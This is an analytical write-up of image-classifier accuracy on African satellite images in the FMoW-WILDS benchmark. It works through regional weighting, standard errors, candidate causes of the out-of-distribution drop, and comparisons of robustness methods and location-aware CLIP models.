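Even without the image counts, the regional table is enough to estimate Africa's share of the OOD test images. Let w be that share, a the accuracy in Africa, b the accuracy on all other images and A the pooled accuracy. Solving the earlier formula for one part of the test set gives

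w = (b − A) / (b − a)

Overall accuracy A is 53.0, and accuracy on Africa a is 32.3. The combined accuracy b of the other four regions depends on their mix, but three of them lie between 55.4 and 55.7, and only Oceania, which has few images, is higher. The formula gives Africa's share w as 2.6 / 23.3, or 11.2%, if b is 55.6, and 11.9% if b is 55.8. Africa should therefore make up 11 or 12 percent of the OOD test images.

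The published counts confirm this. *Suitability Filter* (2025), a paper about testing whether a classifier is still accurate on new, unlabelled data, lists the number of FMoW images from each region.

| Region | ID test images | OOD validation images | OOD test images | Share of OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 2,615 | 4,121 | 4,963 | 22.5% |
| Europe | 5,150 | 7,732 | 5,858 | 26.5% |
| Africa | not listed | 803 | 2,593 | 11.7% |
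| Americas | 3,130 | 6,562 | 8,024 | 36.3% |
| Oceania | not listed | 693 | 666 | 3.0% |

The OOD test counts add up to 22,104, four short of the full 22,108, and the missing four make no difference. With these shares the weighted sum is

0.225 × 55.4 + 0.265 × 55.6 + 0.117 × 32.3 + 0.363 × 55.7 + 0.030 × 59.1 = 53.0

which is exactly the pooled accuracy that Koh and colleagues report. Since the counts and the accuracies come from different papers, the match is also good evidence that both groups used the same test set.

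Africa contributes much less to the ID score. The three listed regions account for 10,895 of the 11,327 ID test images, which leaves 432 for Africa and Oceania together. Africa's share is therefore at most 3.8%, and about 1.9% if the two regions split the remainder evenly. Its share of the OOD test set is at least three times as large.

This change in the mix accounts for part of the pooled drop. Outside Africa, accuracy falls from about 59.6% on the ID test set to 55.7% on the OOD test set, a loss of roughly 4 points, compared with 6.7 points for all regions pooled. African images make up 12% of the OOD images and account for about two fifths of the pooled loss.

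The regional mix also affects the comparison between the two test years. Koh and colleagues point out that pooled accuracy is especially low, at 48.1%, on images from 2017, the year furthest from the training data. *Suitability Filter* includes a separate run of the same baseline in which pooled accuracy falls from 55.5% in 2016 to 48.6% in 2017. In the three large regions taken together, accuracy falls much less, from 56.8% to 54.0%. Africa and Oceania make up 11% of the test images in 2016 and 25% in 2017 (calculated by subtracting the three large regions from each year's total). So the decline in the three large regions accounts for 2.8 of the roughly 7 points, and the other 4 come from Africa and Oceania, which have a lower combined accuracy and supply more of the images in 2017.

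### How far Africa can move the pooled score

Africa has a weight of 0.117, so a 10-point change in its accuracy moves pooled OOD accuracy by 1.17 points. The table varies Africa's accuracy and keeps the other four regions at their baseline scores.

| Accuracy in Africa | Pooled OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 49.2% |
| 22.3% (10 points lower) | 51.8% |
| 32.3% (baseline) | 53.0% |
| 42.3% (10 points higher) | 54.1% |
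| 55.7% (level with the Americas) | 55.7% |
| 69.1% (Africa's ID accuracy) | 57.3% |
| 100% | 60.9% |

A model that got every African image wrong would still score 49%. Raising accuracy in Africa from 22% to 42% nearly doubles the number of correct answers there but adds 2.3 points to the pooled score. The baseline's pooled score has a standard deviation of 0.55 points across training runs, so a 10-point change in Africa changes the pooled score by about two standard deviations. That is also about half the 2.5 points by which a typical FMoW model would miss the linear trend if the models' OOD scores had the spread assumed earlier for illustration. Two models could therefore be next to each other on the trend line and differ by 10 points in Africa.

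The weights also determine how large a gain in one region offsets a loss in another. A 10-point loss in Africa leaves pooled accuracy unchanged if accuracy rises by 3.2 points in the Americas, or by 1.3 points across all regions outside Africa. A developer who optimizes pooled accuracy would accept either trade. Both would lower worst-region accuracy, which is the reason to report it. However, as long as Africa is lowest, a model could lose 10 points in every other region without changing its worst-region accuracy, even though its pooled accuracy would fall by nearly 9 points.

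Pooled accuracy is even less sensitive to accuracy in Africa when researchers are choosing a model. Africa makes up 4.0% of the OOD validation set, so a 10-point change in accuracy there moves pooled validation accuracy by 0.4 points. Choosing settings or a stopping point by that score in effect favors models that do well in Europe and the Americas, which together supply 72% of the validation images.

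### How certain the African scores are

An accuracy of a, measured on n independent images, has a standard error of about √(a(1 − a)/n). For Africa, with 2,593 images and an accuracy of 32.3%, the standard error is 0.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 30.5% to 34.1%. This is precise enough to establish that Africa is far behind, but a one-point difference between two models deserves little weight.

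The ID score is much less certain. *Suitability Filter* reports only groups of at least 666 images, so it doesn't list Africa's ID count. If Africa has half of the remaining 432 images, the standard error is 3.1 points and the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 75%. Even if all 432 were from Africa, the interval would extend more than 4 points on each side.

| Assumed number of African ID test images | Standard error of the 69.1% |
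|---|---|
| 432 (the maximum) | 2.2 points |
| 216 (an even split with Oceania) | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points |

The standard deviations that Koh and colleagues report don't capture this uncertainty, because all three networks were tested on the same images. If those few hundred African images happen to be easy, all three scores will be too high.

The formula also understates the standard errors, because the images are not independent. FMoW often has several images of one place on different dates, and a network that mistakes a hospital for an office building in one image will probably do so in the others. If every place had four images and the network classified either all or none of them correctly, the true standard errors would be twice what the formula gives.

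None of this changes the main finding. Even if the ID test set had only 100 African images and both standard errors were doubled, the 95% interval for Africa's drop would be 36.8 points plus or minus 18.5. Its lower end, about 18 points, would still be three times the drop in the Americas.

Africa's high rank on the ID test set is less certain. It leads the Americas by 7.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 under an even split, not accounting for repeated places. Africa probably did better than the Americas on those images, but the 0.8-point difference between Africa and Oceania is too small to rank them.

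### A second run of the baseline

The 2025 run in *Suitability Filter* gives some independent support. It uses the same network type and training settings, again with three seeds, and also reports accuracy on the OOD validation set. The plus-or-minus figures are 95% intervals across the three networks. The last row is calculated from the published counts and scores because the paper gives no ID score for Africa or Oceania alone.

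| Region | ID test (%) | OOD validation, 2013–2015 (%) | OOD test, 2016–2017 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59.4 ± 1.9 | 56.3 ± 0.7 | 55.7 ± 0.7 |
| Europe | 59.0 ± 0.5 | 63.3 ± 1.1 | 56.4 ± 2.0 |
| Americas | 63.1 ± 1.4 | 58.0 ± 2.1 | 56.2 ± 1.2 |
| Africa | not listed | 50.7 ± 1.3 | 33.5 ± 3.9 |
| Oceania | not listed | 66.4 ± 2.5 | 59.6 ± 0.4 |
| Africa and Oceania together | 71.6 | 58.0 | 38.8 |

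The OOD test scores are all within about 1.2 points of those in the 2021 table, and Africa is again last by more than 20 points. Africa also has the widest interval of the five regions on that test set, so retraining the network changes its score the most.

The ID accuracy of 71.6% for Africa and Oceania is calculated by subtraction. The run's accuracies by year imply about 6,874 correct answers on the whole ID test set, and the three large regions account for about 6,565 of them, which leaves 309 correct answers on the remaining 432 images. Both runs used the same ID test images, so this repeats the 2021 result without adding new evidence about African images. The ID validation set adds some because it covers other places. There, the same method gives about 70% on 446 images from Africa and Oceania, against 60% to 64% in the three large regions. Across both sets, accuracy for Africa and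 Oceania is about 71% on 878 images.

Africa had been near the top on images from before 2013, but it was already the lowest region on the 2013–2015 validation images, at 50.7%, and it fell another 17 points by 2016–2017. Koh and colleagues' own networks had a similar worst-region accuracy of 48.9% on the same validation set. The validation scores suggest that accuracy in Africa had been falling for years rather than collapsing suddenly in 2016, which a comparison of ID and OOD scores alone could not show. Europe gained about 4 points in the validation years before it lost 7.

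### Why the published figures differ slightly

The baseline accuracies for Africa and the Americas differ between versions of the WILDS paper. The final version gives 32.3% for Africa and 55.7% for the Americas. David, Kundaje and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate the shift between regions in *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides for the WILDS team's conference talk. An earlier version of the paper, with eight datasets instead of ten, gives 32.8% and 55.3% in both its regional table and its opening figure.

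An even earlier version had 31.7% for Africa and 56.3% for the Americas. The three African scores span 1.1 points, which is about the standard deviation between training runs, and the ID score moved from 67.4% to 68.9% to 69.1%. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion about regions, but a new method's claimed one-point gain in Africa over the ERM baseline can come entirely from the choice of version.

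### The regional gap in a larger network

A much larger model scored higher with ordinary training but showed a similar pattern, with worst-region accuracy well below pooled accuracy. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) fine-tuned a large version of CLIP and reached a pooled OOD accuracy of 67.1% and a worst-region accuracy of 47.6%.

They do not give a score for each region in their main results, but the weighted sum recovers part of the picture. If the worst region is again Africa, with 11.7% of the images, accuracy in the rest of the world must be

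(67.1 − 0.117 × 47.6) / 0.883 = 69.7%

The larger network's accuracy gap between Africa and the other regions is 22.1 points, compared with 23.4 for the 2021 baseline. On the probit scale, the gaps are 0.58 and 0.60. The larger network gained about 15 points in Africa and 14 elsewhere, so almost all of the regional gap remained.

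## Why accuracy falls in Africa

Crasto and Rolf's larger network was more accurate in every region, but Africa still trailed the others by almost as much, so the cause probably lies more in the images than in the size of the network. Koh and colleagues discuss five possible causes: Africa supplies few training images, its images show a different mix of land-use categories, the continent may have changed a lot over the years the dataset covers, new satellites took some of the later pictures, and African buildings and land may look unlike those elsewhere.

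The baseline correctly classified 69.1% of African images from the training years but only 32.3% of those from 2016 and 2017. Any explanation has to fit both scores. A cause that makes African images harder in every year would have lowered the first score too.

### Retraining with later images

Koh and colleagues ran one experiment relevant to the cause, the mixed-to-test comparison introduced earlier. They replaced half of the 76,863 official training images with held-out images from 2013–2018, retrained the same network with ordinary training and measured its accuracy on both official test sets. The table gives these accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

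| Score | Official training images | Mixed training images | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, pooled | 59.7 (0.65) | 59.0 (0.47) | −0.7 |
| ID, worst region | 58.3 (0.92) | 56.9 (0.80) | −1.4 |
| OOD, pooled | 53.0 (0.55) | 57.4 (0.27) | +4.4 |
| OOD, 2017 only | 48.1 (1.20) | 54.3 (0.22) | +6.2 |
| OOD, worst region | 32.3 (1.25) | 48.6 (0.89) | +16.3 |

Worst-region accuracy on the OOD test set rises by 16.3 points and pooled accuracy by 4.4. Accuracy on the older images falls slightly, by 0.7 points pooled and 1.4 in the worst region. The 16.3-point gain must come from the training data, since both networks are tested on the same images.

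This splits the drop in worst-region accuracy that Koh and colleagues report into two parts:

58.3 − 32.3 = (48.6 − 32.3) + (58.3 − 48.6)

26.0 = 16.3 + 9.7

Retraining recovers 16.3 points of the 26.0-point drop, or 63%, and leaves 9.7. The WILDS paper gives both 26.0 and 16.3 as FMoW's gap between ID and OOD performance, and its main results table uses 16.3. Koh and colleagues write that the gap "shrinks" from 26.0 to 16.3 in the mixed-to-test setting, which could be misread as saying that the retrained network still falls 16.3 points short.

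The remaining 9.7 points are harder to interpret because they are the difference between the official network's accuracy in its weakest region on old images, usually Europe, and the retrained network's accuracy in its weakest region on new ones. For Africa alone, the total drop to explain is 36.8 points. Koh and colleagues report that the retrained network's worst-region accuracy is 48.6% but don't name the region, so its accuracy in Africa must be at least that high. Retraining therefore recovered at least 16.3 of Africa's 36.8 points and left at most 20.5.

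Some of the remaining drop may come from the design of the experiment. Half of the training images are still old, and some of the newer half date from 2013 to 2015, before any OOD test image. Koh and colleagues would have preferred to train only on data from the test period, but they didn't have enough labelled images from that period to match the size of the official training set. They warn that a network that has to fit both periods may do worse than one trained on the later period alone. Fully matched training data would therefore probably recover more than 16.3 points.

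### Is the regional gap gone after retraining?

Koh and colleagues conclude that accuracy differs greatly between regions only when a change of region combines with a change of period. As support, they say that the retrained networks don't show a "large disparity in performance across regions".

In the published scores, the official network's accuracy on the OOD test set is 20.7 points lower in its worst region than overall. Retraining cut that gap by more than half, to 8.8 points. But the retrained network's gap on the ID test set is only 2.1 points, about a quarter as large.

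The pooled score also includes the weak region, which makes the gap look smaller. If the worst region is still Africa, with 11.7% of the images, the other four regions together must score

(57.4 − 0.117 × 48.6) / 0.883 = 58.6%

That leaves Africa 10 points behind the rest of the world, down from 23.4. Chance can't account for this gap, because the standard error of an accuracy near 49% on 2,593 images is about 1 point, or 2 points under the earlier pessimistic assumption about repeated places. The gap is still larger than the official network's drop in accuracy over time in Asia, Europe or the Americas.

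### What else the mixed training set changed

The experiment shows that training on later images helps, but not why, because several things changed at once. The new half had later dates, pictures from newer satellites, perhaps a different mix of categories, and very likely more images of Africa.

Koh and colleagues kept the total number of training images constant but don't report how many came from each region. Africa supplies 2.1% of the official training images, 4.0% of the OOD validation images and 11.7% of the OOD test images. If its share of the roughly 38,400 added images was between 4.0% and 11.7%, the mixed training set had between 2,300 and 5,300 African images, or 1.5 to 3.3 times the 1,582 in the official set. Part of the 16.3-point gain may therefore come from having more African images rather than more recent ones.

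### Few African training images

Crasto and Rolf publish the number of training images from each region.

| Region | Training images | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 17,809 | 23% |
| Europe | 34,816 | 45% |
| Africa | 1,582 | 2% |
| Americas | 20,973 | 27% |
| Oceania | 1,641 | 2% |

Africa is the only region with more OOD test images (2,593) than training images. With ordinary training, the African images contribute about one fiftieth of the average loss, so a network can lower that average while learning little about them. According to Crasto and Rolf, the network may fail to learn the features that identify a category in the rare region, or it may rely on clues that work only in common regions.

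Koh and colleagues, however, point to Oceania, which they say has the fewest training images and yet doesn't lag. According to the counts, Africa has the fewest, by 59 images. Their argument still holds, because the two regions have almost the same amount of training data but are 27 points apart on the OOD test set, a gap that the number of images alone can't explain.

Africa's small number of training images can still matter if images from other regions don't make up for it. Koh and colleagues suggest that infrastructure in Oceania resembles that of the data-rich regions. If so, a network can learn what an Australian shopping mall looks like from thousands of American ones, and Oceania has more useful training data than its own 1,641 images. For Africa, there may be no similar images from other regions. Its 1,582 images average about 26 for each of the 62 categories, and they are unevenly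 distributed.

The same 1,582 images were enough for good accuracy (69.1%) on African pictures from before 2013. A shortage of data can therefore explain the fall only if the later pictures show something that the early ones didn't cover.

### A different mix of categories

Koh and colleagues found that the mix of categories in African images differs greatly from the mix elsewhere. Recreational facilities are much rarer in Africa, and single residential units are much more common. They say this label shift may partly explain the low accuracy.

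A classifier learns how common each category is as well as what it looks like. Because 98% of its training images come from outside Africa, the network will tend to predict "recreational facility" in doubtful cases at roughly the rate that fits Europe and the Americas, which is too high for Africa. But this bias would also affect African images from before 2013, on which the network did well.

To explain the fall, the mix within Africa has to change between the two periods, and by a lot. Accuracy in Africa is

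accuracy = Σ p_k × r_k

where p_k is the share of African images in category k and r_k is the share of those images that the network classifies correctly. In pure label shift, each r_k stays the same and only the shares change. Since every r_k lies between 0 and 1, accuracy can't fall by more than the share of images that moves from one category to another. A fall of 36.8 points would require at least 37% of the African images to change category.

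That minimum assumes that the network gets every image right in the categories that shrink and every image wrong in those that grow. If it instead classified 80% of images correctly in easy categories and 20% in hard ones, the share of images in easy categories would have to drop from 82% to about 21% for average accuracy to fall from 69.1% to 32.3%.

Koh and colleagues compared the mix before and after 2013 and found no shift similar in size to the one between Africa and elsewhere. This is weak evidence against the explanation because the comparison they describe covers the whole dataset. Africa supplies about 2% of the earlier images, so even a complete change in the African mix would hardly show.

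### Change over time

Koh and colleagues put the most weight on time, and their regional scores partly support them. In Asia, Europe and the Americas, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points between the two test sets. If the effects of region and period were additive, accuracy in Africa would have fallen from 69.1% to between 63% and 66%. It fell to 32.3%, so about 31 to 34 points of the drop come from the combination of region and period.

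Koh and colleagues hypothesize that Africa may have changed more drastically than other regions between 2002 and 2018, though they don't measure how much the land changed. New roads, housing and businesses could make later pictures look different from earlier ones.

Accuracy may also fall because the later images show different places, whether or not any given place changed. The number of test images in each period is some evidence for this. Europe has about 1.1 OOD test images for each ID test image, Asia 1.9 and the Americas 2.6. Africa has at least 6, and about 12 if it supplied half of the ID images from outside the three large regions. FMoW's African images are heavily concentrated in the later years, so the later ones may come from countries, towns or kinds of settlement that the early ones barely cover.

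A network for Africa needs regular retraining if the ground itself changed, or training images from a wider range of places if only the images' coverage changed. In the second case, accuracy on the early images was high only because they came from a narrow and familiar set.

### New satellites

Newer satellites may produce pictures with different sharpness, colour or viewing angle, and a network trained on older pictures may handle them badly. Koh and colleagues considered WorldView-3, which came into service in 2014, after the last training image was taken. They found that accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp change when the satellite arrived, and concluded that other factors caused the drop.

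A gradual decline is weaker evidence than Koh and colleagues suggest, because a new satellite usually takes over gradually. If a network is 20 points less accurate on the new satellite's images, and that satellite supplies 10%, 20% and then 30% of images in successive years, overall accuracy will be 2, 4 and then 6 points below its original level. Koh and colleagues also don't say whether they checked Africa separately.

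The other regions provide a better argument against satellites as the main cause. WorldView-3 was not confined to Africa, and the three large regions lost only 3 to 6 points. Satellites could explain Africa's 37-point fall only if the new ones took a far larger share of the pictures there, or if their pictures reduced the network's accuracy much more there than elsewhere. The second is possible, because features learned from 1,582 African images may be less robust to a change of sensor than features learned from thousands of European images.

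Koh and colleagues recommend more work on such factors, which change over time but which researchers may be able to control for. FMoW also records cloud cover and the direction from which the satellite took the picture, which could matter in the same way.

### Buildings and land use unlike those elsewhere

Shopping malls can look very different from one region to another. Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Performance under Geographic Distribution Shifts*, tested whether such differences predict how well a network transfers. They trained a separate network on each of FMoW's five continents and tested it on the other four, ignoring image dates. For each pair of continents, they used embeddings (numerical descriptions of the images) from pretrained networks to measure the distance between the two sets of images, then compared that distance with the loss of accuracy.

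Greater distance went with greater loss. The paper calls the correlation moderate, but the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.27, so it could easily be chance. If each of the 20 ordered pairs of continents counts as one observation, those p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.26 to 0.34 in size. The number of kilometres between two continents didn't predict the loss at all.

Five continents give few pairs to work with. In a follow-up by the same group, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, moved from continents to 25 countries. For each pair they trained one network on the source country and one on the target country, tested both on the target, and calculated the relative change:

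Δ = (accuracy of the source network − accuracy of the target network) / accuracy of the target network

If a network trained on the target country reaches 60% and one trained on another country reaches 45%, Δ is −25%, the drop relative to the first network. The researchers then measured the distance between the two countries by optimal transport, which matches the images of one country with those of the other so that the total difference between matched images is as small as possible. The best measure on FMoW used embeddings of the images' coordinates instead of the satellite images themselves. The embeddings came from GeoCLIP, a model pretrained on Flickr photos and their locations. The distances and the losses had a rank correlation of about 0.65 in absolute value.

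This is decent evidence that unfamiliar surroundings make transfer harder, and it fits the suggestion that Oceania, though remote, resembles richer regions. It is weak evidence about Africa's fall, for three reasons:

- The 25 countries are those with abundant images in most categories. With so few African images in FMoW, the rule probably leaves out most of the continent.
- A distance calculated from coordinates doesn't show why two countries differ. They could have different-looking buildings, a different mix of categories or a different climate.
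- The experiments leave out time, and the networks in the WILDS baseline had trained on African images and did well on those from the same years.

Both studies also use more images than the 141,696 in the five WILDS splits. The continent study uses about 200,000 and the country study uses 152,196, so both must draw on other parts of the source collection.

Images from one region can differ from those elsewhere in two ways. They may look unfamiliar, or the same appearance may have a different meaning. Koh and colleagues give an example of the second from PovertyMap, another WILDS dataset, where the task is to estimate household wealth from satellite images. Earlier researchers used metal roofs as a sign of wealthier homes in Kenya and Uganda, but in other countries metal roofs might mark the poorer ones. Training on more varied images helps with unfamiliar scenes, but it helps less when the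 same scene needs a different label in a different place, unless the network is also given the location.

### The DSGR dataset

A dataset designed around region avoids some of these problems. In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) introduced Domain Shift across Geographic Regions (DSGR), a large collection of satellite images for land-use classification, because they thought existing datasets did not capture regional differences well enough. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's *DSGR* page lists Africa and Oceania as areas of particular emphasis.

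Al-Emadi and colleagues train the networks on either one source region or several, without any data from the target region. DSGR therefore tests how hard a new region is, while FMoW's African result is for a region that the network had already trained on.

Training methods designed for unfamiliar domains all had similarly weak results on DSGR. Ordinary training (ERM) did much better when it started from CLIP, surpassing even the latest specialized methods.

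Al-Emadi and colleagues attribute the problem to the scarcity of images from regions such as Africa and Oceania. CLIP's success fits that view, because pretraining on a huge and varied collection could make up for some of the missing data. It fits equally well with the view that African scenes look different, since a broadly pretrained network was probably trained on more kinds of scene. In FMoW, however, an equally small training set did little harm to accuracy in Oceania, which is a reason not to group it with Africa.

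Al-Emadi's related paper on detecting objects in satellite images, *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (2025), is more specific about causes. It lists natural landscapes, climate zones, architectural styles, economic development, culture and settlement patterns, and treats them all as changes in how the images look. These are plausible sources of regional difference, but only some, especially economic development and settlement, could change fast enough to matter between 2013 and 2017.

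### Experiments that could separate the causes

Koh and colleagues directly checked only one cause, the arrival of WorldView-3. The comparison with Oceania is indirect evidence about sample size. The fall on FMoW could also come from changes in the African mix of categories, changes on the ground or the distinct look of African scenes, but these causes remain untested. Testing them would require experiments that change one thing at a time.

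| Proposed cause | Experiment on FMoW | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Few African images | Retrain with later images but hold the number of African ones at 1,582 | Most of the 16.3-point gain disappears |
| Different mix of categories | Reweight the network's accuracy in each category on early African images to match the later mix | The reweighted score is close to 32% |
| Change on the ground | Score early and late pictures of the same African places | The late pictures do much worse |
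| New satellites | Score later African images separately for each satellite | Pictures from the older satellites still score near 69% |
| Scenes unlike those elsewhere | Add later images from every region except Africa | Accuracy in Africa hardly improves |

*Pretrain Where?* (2026), a study of how the diversity of pretraining data affects models for satellite images, uses a version of FMoW with images from the Sentinel satellites. It builds a global subset with equal numbers of images from each continent, and separate subsets for single continents. Each subset keeps only its own 20 most frequent categories, which could help with sample size by giving every category enough examples. However, the categories can differ between continents, so scores on the African and European subsets would not be directly comparable.

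The small number of early African test images limits several of these experiments. The ID test set has at most 432 of them, or about 7 per category, which is too few to estimate the accuracy in each category precisely. Researchers could add the early African images from the ID validation set or hold out part of the training set, but the latter would shrink a training sample that may already be too small.

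## Which models do best in Africa, and whether better models close the gap

The ID test set has too few early African images to determine why accuracy fell, but the OOD test set has 2,593 later ones, enough to compare models. Since 2021, larger networks have improved accuracy about as much in Africa as elsewhere, so the gap between Africa and other regions has hardly changed. Training on later images and giving the network each image's coordinates have both reduced the gap substantially.

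### The 2021 ranking

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM) with three methods designed for robustness. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

| Method | Pooled, OOD test | Africa, OOD test | Worst region, OOD validation | Africa, ID test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.0 (0.55) | 32.3 (1.25) | 48.9 (0.62) | 69.1 (2.64) |
| Group DRO | 52.1 (0.50) | 30.8 (0.81) | 46.5 (0.25) | 69.2 (0.28) |
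| IRM | 50.8 (0.13) | 30.0 (1.37) | 47.5 (1.57) | 69.7 (2.16) |
| CORAL | 50.5 (0.36) | 31.7 (1.24) | 47.1 (0.43) | 69.2 (2.92) |

Africa had the lowest accuracy of any region on the OOD test set for all four methods, so the second column is also their worst-region accuracy. ERM has the highest OOD test accuracy, both pooled and in Africa. CORAL has the lowest pooled accuracy but the second highest in Africa.

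CORAL's move up the ranking is probably noise. It leads Group DRO by 0.9 points in Africa, about one standard error of the difference. Even the largest difference in Africa, 2.3 points between ERM and IRM, is only about 2.1 standard errors, and with three runs per method a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The pooled ranking is more certain, with ERM ahead of CORAL by 2.5 points, more than six standard errors.

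The other two columns also suggest that the ranking of methods in Africa isn't stable. IRM is second on the validation years and last on the test years. ERM is last on African images from before 2013, although the four methods are within 0.6 points of each other there.

CORAL also has the smallest gap between Africa and the rest of the world, 21.3 points against ERM's 23.4. The gap is smaller because CORAL is less accurate than ERM in Africa and loses even more accuracy elsewhere. A regional gap should therefore always be read alongside the accuracy in Africa.

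Koh and colleagues treated each year as a domain, so none of the three methods was set up to equalize performance across regions. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether such methods can improve accuracy in Africa.

### The trend for the worst region

If better models were closing the gap, worst-region accuracy would rise faster than the linear trend between ID and OOD scores. Miller and colleagues plotted worst-region OOD accuracy against pooled ID accuracy on probit axes and found a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98 on both the OOD validation and test sets. They also found that pretrained models stayed on the FMoW trend, and they reached similar conclusions when they compared these models on different subsets of FMoW's regions.

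The fit is looser in the experiments that varied the settings, the training time or the number of training images for three kinds of model. R² is above 0.99 for pooled accuracy in every such experiment, but for worst-region accuracy it is reported only as above 0.91. If R² were exactly at those limits, a typical model's distance from the line would be 10% of the models' spread in pooled accuracy and 30% of their spread in worst-region accuracy.

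Some of this extra scatter is expected because Africa's sample is smaller. The standard error of an accuracy measured on its 2,593 images is about 0.9 points, compared with 0.3 for the whole OOD test set.

Worst-region accuracy closely follows a line when plotted against ID accuracy, so Africa lags predictably. A model with a better ID score will usually do better in Africa too, but users there should expect accuracy well below the pooled figure from nearly every model on the line. Miller and colleagues found little sign of models with equally good ID scores performing very differently in Africa.

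How the gap changes as models improve depends on the slopes. Suppose that accuracy in Africa and accuracy elsewhere each follow a line against the ID score, and that the two lines have the same slope. The distance between them is then constant in probit units, though not in percentage points. With a constant distance of 0.6, the 2021 baseline's value, the scores would be:

| Accuracy outside Africa | Accuracy in Africa | Gap in points |
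|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.0% | 17.0 |
| 50% | 27.4% | 22.6 |
| 70% | 47.0% | 23.0 |
| 90% | 75.2% | 14.8 |
| 98% | 92.7% | 5.3 |

As accuracy rises, the gap in points first widens, then stays almost flat between 50% and 70%, and shrinks only when the models are very good. It can never exceed 23.6 points. FMoW models have been in the flat range since 2021, so steady progress along parallel lines would keep the gap near 23 points. A small reduction in points therefore does not show that a model is fairer to Africa. The probit gap is a better test because it stays constant when all regions improve together along such lines.

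### Scores since 2021

The next table gives both measures for the 2021 networks and those of Crasto and Rolf. The first three rows come from Koh and colleagues, and the other seven come from Crasto and Rolf, who fine-tuned a CLIP network with 428 million parameters. The last three columns are calculated assuming that the worst region is always Africa, which has 11.7% of the test images.

| Training method | Year | Pooled OOD (%) | Worst region (%) | Rest of the world (%) | Gap in points | Gap in probit units |
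|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ERM | 2021 | 53.0 | 32.3 | 55.7 | 23.4 | 0.60 |
| DenseNet, CORAL, years as domains | 2021 | 50.5 | 31.7 | 53.0 | 21.3 | 0.55 |
| DenseNet, ERM, half the training images from 2013–2018 | 2021 | 57.4 | 48.6 | 58.6 | 10.0 | 0.25 |
| CLIP, ERM | 2025 | 67.1 | 47.6 | 69.7 | 22.1 | 0.58 |
| CLIP, IRM, regions as domains | 2025 | 64.7 | 48.4 | 66.9 | 18.5 | 0.48 |
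| CLIP, CORAL, regions as domains | 2025 | 65.3 | 49.4 | 67.4 | 18.0 | 0.47 |
| CLIP, Group DRO, regions as domains | 2025 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 0.44 |
| CLIP, D³G, regions as domains | 2025 | 66.9 | 50.4 | 69.1 | 18.7 | 0.49 |
| CLIP, coordinates joined to the image features | 2025 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 67.7 | 14.9 | 0.39 |
| CLIP, D³G with coordinates | 2025 | 66.6 | 55.8 | 68.0 | 12.2 | 0.32 |

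With ordinary training, the CLIP network has almost the same probit gap as the DenseNet. This is consistent with parallel lines, but two networks are too few to establish that pattern.

The DenseNet trained partly on later images was slightly more accurate in Africa than the CLIP network with ordinary training, 48.6% against 47.6%, even though its pooled accuracy was almost 10 points lower. It also has the smallest gap in the table. For users in Africa, replacing half of the training images with more recent ones may help as much as using a far larger network. This isn't quite a fair comparison of methods, because the DenseNet, unlike the CLIP networks, had training images from the test period.

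### Regions as domains

Crasto and Rolf ran the same three robustness methods as Koh and colleagues but used regions instead of years as domains. They also ran D³G, which trains a separate output layer, or "head", for each region. For each image, D³G combines the heads' predictions, giving more weight to heads from regions similar to the image's own.

All four methods beat ERM in the worst region, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, whereas in 2021 ERM did best there. The change may come from the choice of domains or from the larger network, since the two experiments differ in both. Only D³G's lead is clearly larger than chance would explain. Group DRO's 2.4-point lead is about 1.6 standard errors.

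Sampling may explain part of the improvement. In the 2021 experiments, CORAL and IRM were trained on images sampled evenly from the domains. If Crasto and Rolf kept that scheme, Africa's share of the training images for these two methods rose from 2% to about 20%.

IRM, CORAL and Group DRO each lost 2 to 3 points of accuracy outside Africa. Group DRO, for example, gained 2.4 points in Africa but lost 2.7 elsewhere. D³G did best in Africa and lost only 0.6 points elsewhere, so on these figures it is the best choice of the four.

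### Coordinates as an input

The largest gain came from giving the network each picture's location. The 2021 networks received only the image, although FMoW records its coordinates. Crasto and Rolf use a location encoder, a small network that turns latitude and longitude into a list of numbers and learns to give similar numbers to places that are similar for the task. Their main encoder builds on GeoCLIP, the model pretrained on Flickr photos and their locations.

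Their best model combines this encoder with D³G. Its prediction for an image x taken at location l is

f(x, l) = Σ_j β_j(l) × h_j(x)

where h_j(x) is the output of the head for region j and β_j(l) is a learned measure of how closely location l is related to that region. The original D³G calculates these weights from the region label, so every African image gets the same weights. With coordinates, the weights can differ between Cairo and Kampala. If a town in southern Africa has suburbs like those in Australia, the network can rely more on the head for Oceania there.

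During training, a second small classifier has to guess the region from the encoder's output. The total loss is

total loss = classification loss + 0.2 × region-guessing loss

The second term pushes the encoder to organize locations by region. After training, Crasto and Rolf discard the region classifier, so the finished model needs only the image and its coordinates. The additions increase the number of trainable parameters from 428 million to 429 million.

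The location model reached 55.8% accuracy in the worst region, which Crasto and Rolf describe as a 4-point improvement over the best entry on the public WILDS leaderboard in November 2025 (51.8%). Compared with ordinary training (ERM) of the same CLIP network, worst-region accuracy is 8.2 points higher and pooled accuracy is 0.5 points lower. If the worst region is Africa, the location model correctly classifies about 210 more African images than ERM and about 320 fewer images from elsewhere.

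The location model's gain is too large to be ordinary scatter around the worst-region trend. Its worst-region accuracy is about 0.2 probit units above ERM's, at almost the same pooled OOD accuracy. If the spread of the models' scores is half a probit unit, as assumed earlier for illustration, an R² of 0.98 implies that models typically fall 0.07 probit units from the line. Crasto and Rolf don't report ID accuracy, so the location model's exact position relative to the line is unknown.

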